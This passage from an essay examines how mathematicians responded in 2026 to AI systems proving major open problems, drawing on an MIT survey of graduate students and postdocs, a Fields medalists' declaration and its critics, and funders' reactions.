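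Four months later, thousands of mathematicians signed a declaration against the way AI companies were solving their problems. Their reaction is a good test of whether people resist AI that takes the core of their role, because research universities hire and promote mathematicians mainly for proving theorems, which AI can now do.

### From one conjecture to hundreds of results

Over the summer, AI began to write whole papers. *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics* (Weinreich, 2026) describes an experiment that three researchers reported on July 7. One of them, Ronnie Cheng, had finished a paper in combinatorics but not yet released it. An AI system called Danus solved the same problem and wrote an equivalent proof without access to Cheng's work. That summer, Anthropic's model Fable also disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about which polynomial maps have an inverse. The counterexample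 is easy to check by hand, but it is much harder to see where it came from.

On September 8, OpenAI announced a solution to one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a $1 million prize. The AI proved that a smooth flow governed by the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can reach infinite speed in a finite time. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (Gamburd, 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents produced the 166-page proof in 88 hours, along with 616,000 lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs. When Gamburd wrote, shortly after the announcement, nobody had publicly reported reading the whole proof.

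Tristan Buckmaster of the Courant Institute in New York had spent a year working on the same problem with the number theorist Levent Alpöge. Buckmaster described their work in a public statement twelve hours before OpenAI's announcement.

On October 6, OpenAI released solutions to more than 700 other open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Xiaolei Wu, who works on group theory (the study of symmetry), woke up to messages containing the list. It included "almost all the major open problems in my field", Wu wrote in *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection of mathematicians' responses on the blog Proofs and Prompts.

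In November, Alpöge, by then at Anthropic, announced a proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, made with Claude in about six weeks. It implies the Riemann hypothesis, a statement from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026) reports that the proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean code, which others compiled and checked independently. A month earlier, Terence Tao had estimated that people and AI would prove the hypothesis together around 2050. Mathematicians at the University of Waterloo and elsewhere started writing a version that people could follow.

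### What young mathematicians told the survey

Graduate students and postdocs have the most to lose from these results, because few of them have a permanent job or a reputation. Brandenberger and colleagues, three graduate students at MIT, surveyed 268 of them between September 17 and October 8. About 85% were graduate students and the rest postdocs. The respondents came from nearly 60 institutions, mostly in the United States, and most worked in pure mathematics.

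All the respondents were volunteers. The researchers asked colleagues at other universities to forward the survey, and it also spread by word of mouth, so nobody knows how many people saw it but didn't answer. Worried mathematicians may have been more likely to respond. The researchers call the survey an "informal temperature check" and warn against generalizing about what mathematicians believe.

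The researchers were most struck that 69.9% of respondents thought their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the last couple of months. They published most of their other results as charts. Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026) and Romero's *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (2026) give numbers for these charts. The two accounts agree where they overlap, and their percentages are consistent with the number of people who answered each question.

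| Question | People who answered | Negative answers | Positive answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of staying in academic mathematics | 266 | 69.9% lower | About 9% higher |
| Effect of AI on getting a tenure-track job | 262 | 76.3% harder | 6.9% easier |
| Motivation to do research | 263 | 77% less | 10% more |
| Using AI for research (users only) | 230 | 54.8% dislike it | 31% like it |
| AI solving a problem they had worked on | 264 | 76.5% unhappy | 6 people very happy |

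The 69.9% figure includes anyone whose chance of staying had fallen at all, so a student who went from 90% to 85% counts the same as one who went from 90% to 10%. Radar Digital reports that 81% had considered changing their plans because of AI, but only 8% had already decided to. Romero calls the survey a picture of "a dying field", which is premature when so few had decided to leave. However, almost everyone answered before October 6, and all of them answered before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so their views may have changed since then.

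The 76.5% who would be unhappy if AI solved their problem amount to about 202 people, of whom 86 would be very unhappy. The survey did not ask how they would feel if another mathematician solved it, so this result is not clear support for the popular claim. Many would probably be unhappy if a colleague got there first too, since scientists fear being scooped by other people more than the consequences justify. The question also covered both AI companies and individuals using AI, so the answers can't show whether it matters which of them solves the problem.

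Of the 227 respondents who listed their uses of AI, 85% searched the literature with it, 68% looked for mathematical errors, 54% proved specific results and 13% generated whole proofs. Use falls as the task gets closer to the core of the role, as the popular claim predicts. But more than half had already used AI to prove something, and some respondents may not have tried it for whole proofs yet because it had only recently become good at them.

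Most of those who used AI for research did not enjoy it, unlike the doctors who tried AI scribes. Yet DeepTech reports that about 17% of all respondents spent $200 a month on the most expensive ChatGPT subscription, a large expense for someone living on a student stipend. Competition probably explains much of this use. One doctoral student avoided AI in order to learn to solve problems, and then saw students who used it publish more papers.

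### Secrecy and abandoned problems

The survey's free-text answers describe changes in how people work, which are better evidence than feelings about an imagined event. In one case, members of a laboratory told a visiting graduate student about a problem they had agreed to solve with little help from AI. The visitor then privately sent the head of the laboratory an AI-generated proof. One member was not surprised that AI could solve the problem but found it "unnerving" that the visitor had not warned them.

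Others had become secretive to prevent this. One respondent used to love talking about unfinished work but was now afraid to after seeing AI results ruin collaborators' papers. Another thought it was no longer safe to mention open problems or future directions in a paper. Gamburd sees this as a return to the time before scientific journals, when Niccolò Tartaglia revealed his solution of cubic equations to Gerolamo Cardano only after Cardano swore to keep it secret. Mathematicians became more open once they could get credit for a result by publishing it, but that arrangement works less well if a reader with an AI can finish the work first.

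Some respondents also avoided well-known problems. One avoided at least two projects because of the risk of spending two months on a conjecture that AI would then solve immediately. Another believed people could no longer publish partial results, because somebody might quickly solve the full problem. A third found it harder to justify building a theory in small steps after AI had solved the problem meant to test it. Foliation theorists left their subject for similar reasons when Thurston was solving its problems, but they could move to a field where he wasn't working.

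AI had slowed one respondent's research in a different way. A fully AI-generated paper closely related to their project appeared, and they needed to understand it to avoid repeating its results. They could not work out what the main theorem meant, and none of the paper's human authors could explain it clearly. The project had been stuck for several weeks.

The researchers published a random half of the free-text answers and did not count how many people described each problem, so we cannot know how common these experiences are.

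Some answers were positive. One person was relieved that publishing new results might matter less, because this would "kill the toxic publish-or-perish culture". Others understood papers faster or got stuck less often. A respondent who had used AI to answer several of their own research questions was excited to see the solutions but felt "depleted" of the struggle with a problem, which they missed. Another was getting more done but had become much more pessimistic, because AI might soon overtake them at the remaining tasks too.

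### Would proof digestion be a good job?

If AI proves the theorems, mathematicians could concentrate on proof digestion, which means explaining the results in talks, surveys and textbooks. Tao has suggested giving people who verify and digest proofs some of the prestige that used to go to whoever proved a theorem first. Brandenberger and colleagues asked whether people would still want a career in mathematics if proof digestion became its main creative task. DeepTech reports that more than half said they would not.

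This is surprising, because respondents' favorite aspects of mathematics were understanding a subject deeply and creating or appreciating beauty, with solving problems third. Digesting proofs would seem to leave people with the part they like best.

One explanation is that many mathematicians understand a subject by trying to solve its problems. A respondent compared an AI proof to a bridge between two mountains. They could walk across and be sure every plank was solid, but they had never touched the rock in the valley below and did not know why the bridge had to be there. Weinreich similarly thinks mathematicians understand work they have written up themselves better than work they read or review.

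People also doubted that anyone would pay for proof digestion. One respondent suspected that tenured professors were promoting the idea because they were wondering what to do once AI outclassed them. Another objected to the word "digestion" because they believed AI companies had introduced it.

AI may also take over the explaining. When Tao published an explanation of the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, he disclosed that he was reporting ideas he had got from AI. Weinreich compares this to a trick in which a novice plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The novice is certain to win one game or draw both, but contributes nothing to either. *Math after AI* (2026) warns that anyone hoping AI will be inherently unable to write explanations, pose problems or build theories will be disappointed.

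But proof digestion might attract more people if it brought credit. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, proposes giving new and compelling "motivated explanations" academic credit similar to that for proofs of open problems. The survey didn't specify the pay or status of the work, so some people may have rejected it because they expected it to be poorly rewarded, not because they disliked the work itself. In the earlier model, r is the value of whatever fills the hours that AI frees, and for most respondents the r of proof digestion, as they imagined it, would be too low to keep them in mathematics.

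### The declaration and its critics

Three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, Tao (2026) posted *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics. About 8,000 people had endorsed it by late September. Signing is much easier than going on strike, so the number of signatures is a weak measure of how strongly people feel. But the medalists are already famous, so they are unlikely to have written it out of fear for their pay or reputation.

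The medalists argue that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal, understanding. A solution to a famous problem used to mean somebody had found new ideas. Other mathematicians would discuss and simplify these ideas, often for years, until students could learn them from a textbook. AI companies treat problems as benchmarks for their models and often rush to announce solutions without a proper explanation or credit for earlier work. The medalists accept that AI could help people study mathematics, but fear that mass-producing answers "could destroy fertile ground".

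If the medalists are right about the goal of mathematics, AI has taken over a means to that goal rather than the core of the role, and their objection is poor evidence for the popular claim. But the core of a role also depends on what employers hire for and reward. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoc in Munich, points out in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that departments count papers and citations. He finds it strange to reward output for decades and then blame machines for producing it efficiently. According to DeepTech, the German mathematician Moritz Kaßmann told a newspaper that being first to prove a theorem was still the central standard for hiring and promotion until late August. By that standard, proving theorems was the core of the role, even for mathematicians who care more about understanding.

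Timothy Gowers, another Fields medalist, agreed that mathematics was in crisis but did not sign the letter. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) describes a spectrum of mathematicians, from those who solve problems in order to understand mathematics to those who seek understanding in order to solve problems. He did not want to tell people closer to the problem-solving end, including himself, that their attitude was wrong. His account suggests that AI proofs take more from some mathematicians than from others. Nicholas Williams, responding to OpenAI's October results, felt sad for "those of us who like to solve problems".

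AI had already overtaken some of Gowers's own research. His group in Cambridge was studying how people prove interesting theorems in order to make computers do the same. Language models then learned to prove such theorems without the group's insights, which removed one of the main practical reasons for the project. Gowers still finds the question of how people prove theorems interesting and valuable, and he has not turned against AI.

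Weinreich takes a much more radical position, calling for "total opposition" to AI in mathematics. He compares mathematicians to athletes, whose job is to play their sport well. In his view, a paper is valuable mainly because it certifies that a person practiced mathematics and came to understand something. He wants departments to reserve some jobs for mathematicians who avoid AI and to give more weight to AI-free papers in promotion decisions. *Math after AI* notes that it is unclear whether such papers could cite results obtained with AI. If they couldn't, the people writing them would be cut off from a growing part of the subject.

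Weinreich also objects to AI because of its environmental harm and the danger that companies will lose control of it. These reasons would apply even if AI only did mathematicians' paperwork. His essay led to the Association for Human Mathematics, which began on September 9 with more than 100 mathematicians and had about 700 members later that month.

Henry Wilton, responding to the October results, described open problems as a resource that mathematicians had built up over decades or centuries and that gave the community long-term goals and a way to measure progress. He thought it would take months to check and understand even the solutions he cared about. He also criticized OpenAI for not naming its papers' authors, not submitting the papers to journals, and not disclosing how it chose the problems or how often its attempts failed.

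Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician who works at Google DeepMind, predicted that the medalists' objections "will not age well". He argued that mathematicians already build on theorems whose proofs they have not fully understood, so they can do the same with proofs by AI. He compared their problem-solving to finding a ship's longitude, a skill that once won scientists prizes but that nobody misses now that GPS does it. A sailor just wants to know where the ship is, so the comparison is less convincing for people who became mathematicians because they enjoy working out the answer.

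Others welcomed the results while arguing that mathematics had to change. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) call the growth of mathematical knowledge "extremely exciting". They want the profession to move away from an "ownership culture" based on priority and publication records, and hiring committees to judge people more by talks, discussions and oral examinations. Roman Sauer was stunned to find that OpenAI's AI had used one of his favorite techniques in two very different solutions. He concluded that mathematicians should expand their idea of their role instead of retreating to whatever still seems human. Shing-Tung Yau, a Fields medalist at Tsinghua University, called the proof of the Riemann hypothesis a good omen. He is starting a journal for AI-assisted mathematics, according to DeepTech.

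### Which objections support the claim

Only some of these objections stem from the loss of the core task. The table sorts all of the objections by what would have to change for each to disappear.

| Cause | Typical objection | What would answer it | Bearing on the popular claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost activity | There is little point in working on a problem that AI can solve overnight | Problems that AI leaves to people | Supports it directly |
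| Credit | Papers no longer show who is a good mathematician | Other ways to judge ability | Supports it, because credit is part of the core |
| Funding | Universities may buy AI instead of hiring people | Secure jobs and grants | Offers a rival explanation |
| Training | Students will have no suitable problems to learn from | New ways to train and motivate students | Mostly separate |
| Speed | Results arrive faster than people can understand them | Slower releases and better explanations | Mostly separate |

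Many mathematicians raise several of these objections together. The declaration is mainly about training, speed and credit for earlier ideas. Weinreich emphasizes the activity, and Wilton objects to both the loss of problems and how OpenAI released its solutions. If OpenAI had published one well-explained proof a month, some of the anger about the October results might have disappeared.

Concern about training overlaps with concern about the activity of solving problems, because people learn by trying to solve them. As a boy, Gowers failed to prove Fermat's Last Theorem but discovered a pattern in the differences between successive powers of whole numbers. He later understood that topic better because he had found the pattern himself. The economist Joshua Gans makes a similar point about libraries in *The Mathematicians are struggling* (2026). People looking for a book on a library shelf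 often noticed a better one nearby, and they lost that chance when they began searching online.

A senior mathematician who has lost nothing personally can still worry about students' training, and that concern is related to the core of the role. AI can take over busywork without much effect on students, although some tedious work is useful training. The effect on training is likely to be larger if AI solves the field's main problems.

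One survey respondent would be "extremely excited" about AI in mathematics if they could set aside job security, public funding and damage to the environment, so they don't object to AI proving theorems. Another was less worried about getting a tenure-track job than about what value they would bring to it in five or ten years. A third disliked the "maximum AI" version of mathematics enough that they might leave, even if they could compete by using it. Secure funding would probably satisfy the first respondent but not the other two.

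The survey did not ask people to rank their reasons, so it cannot show which group is larger. Respondents with very different opinions of AI agreed most about its broader effects outside mathematics, the strain on reviewing, and unequal access to computing power. None of these is specifically about losing the core of their role. *On AI and Progress in Mathematics* (Runge, 2026) proposes to address unequal access through a publicly governed AI that would give every mathematician the same computing budget. This would make competition fairer, but mathematicians whose problems AI had solved would still have lost them.

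### Giving one's own problem to AI

Some researchers voluntarily hand over the core of their role. Suppose three computer scientists have spent years looking for a faster way to find the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. They give the problem to an AI, which comes up with all the main ideas. The researchers then check, simplify and publish the solution.

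This is close to proof digestion, the job that most of the young mathematicians did not want. But the three researchers chose the problem, decided when to use AI, and published the solution under their own names. A mathematician whose problem appears on OpenAI's list has none of these choices. The difference is like the one between screenwriters who can decide whether to use ChatGPT and loan consultants who have to accept a computer's decision.

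In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, Baker (2026) describes using AI to prove new theorems as well as to do administrative work, prepare teaching notes and proofread exams. He calls it a "fantastic tool" for himself "at this stage in my career". His career stage matters because an established mathematician has less need to prove their ability. One survey respondent asked how hiring committees would know that the respondent was smart if an AI could replicate their papers.

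Even people who choose to use AI can lose self-credit. Another respondent had published a couple of papers that were "essentially write-ups of AI-discovered proofs". They thought the results were nice and good for their CV, but were not proud of them. Much like the students who only approved ChatGPT's stories, this respondent had recognition without a sense of achievement.

One researcher's choice to use AI also affects everyone else who was working on the problem. The visitor who sent a laboratory an AI proof had chosen to use AI, but the laboratory had agreed not to. For its members, the result was similar to an AI company solving the problem. A norm of using AI only on "their own" problems would be hard for people to apply, because nobody owns a published conjecture.

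Using AI also doesn't prevent people from being beaten to a result by an AI company with more computing power. Buckmaster and Alpöge used AI in their work on fluids, yet OpenAI announced its solution first. Their work was still easier for people to learn from than OpenAI's. Tao recalled that Buckmaster explained its main ideas to him in half an hour on the phone. Gamburd objects to AI when nobody understands why a theorem is true, so he has little objection to this kind of assistance.

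### What funders have done

Many mathematicians fear that funders will stop paying for research that AI can do. One survey respondent imagined a university choosing between $2,000 of AI use for a professor and $40,000 a year for a postdoc, and had "no faith" that administrators would choose well. DeepTech reports that nearly 70% of respondents worried that funding for pure mathematics would move to private AI companies.

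So far, these are predictions. None of the published survey answers mentions a grant cut because AI had solved its problem, and neither does DeepTech's account of how institutions responded. In fall 2025, the US National Science Foundation cut the budgets of its existing mathematics institutes while launching a new one for computer-aided reasoning. But this was months before AI disproved the unit distance conjecture, so the proofs of 2026 cannot have caused those cuts. Grants also usually last several years, so any effect on new awards would take time to appear.

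The clearest response from a funder has been to spend more on AI in mathematics. In mid-October, the Simons Foundation, a major private funder of mathematics, announced a $15 million program with OpenAI and Anthropic. The foundation distributes the support, which pays for workshops, checks of AI-assisted results and work on professional norms. Grant recipients also get access to AI models and computing power. Anthropic later offered free use of Claude through the Simons Foundation and the National Science Foundation, and in November OpenAI said it would expand free access for up to 200,000 researchers worldwide.

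A commenter on Tao's blog objected that $15 million would pay for only a few dozen two-year postdocs. If each postdoc cost $150,000 a year including overheads, the whole budget would cover 50. The commenter also complained that much of the money would help AI companies by paying people to check and absorb their results. The program does pay for some of the work of understanding AI proofs, which many young mathematicians doubted anyone would fund. It does little about the shortage of permanent jobs, their main career problem.

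Free access to AI could even increase the pressure on people who would rather not use it. It helps a student who cannot afford $200 a month, but it also removes one reason for a supervisor to accept slower work. In a statement on November 13, the German Mathematical Society instead called on mathematicians to create new conditions for young researchers, who face the greatest pressure from evaluation.

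DeepTech expects that universities will still need mathematicians to teach, which should give the current generation a few years to adapt. If so, some mathematicians will keep their salaries after AI has taken over most of the research they were trained to do. Their reactions would be especially informative, because lost income could not explain any objections.
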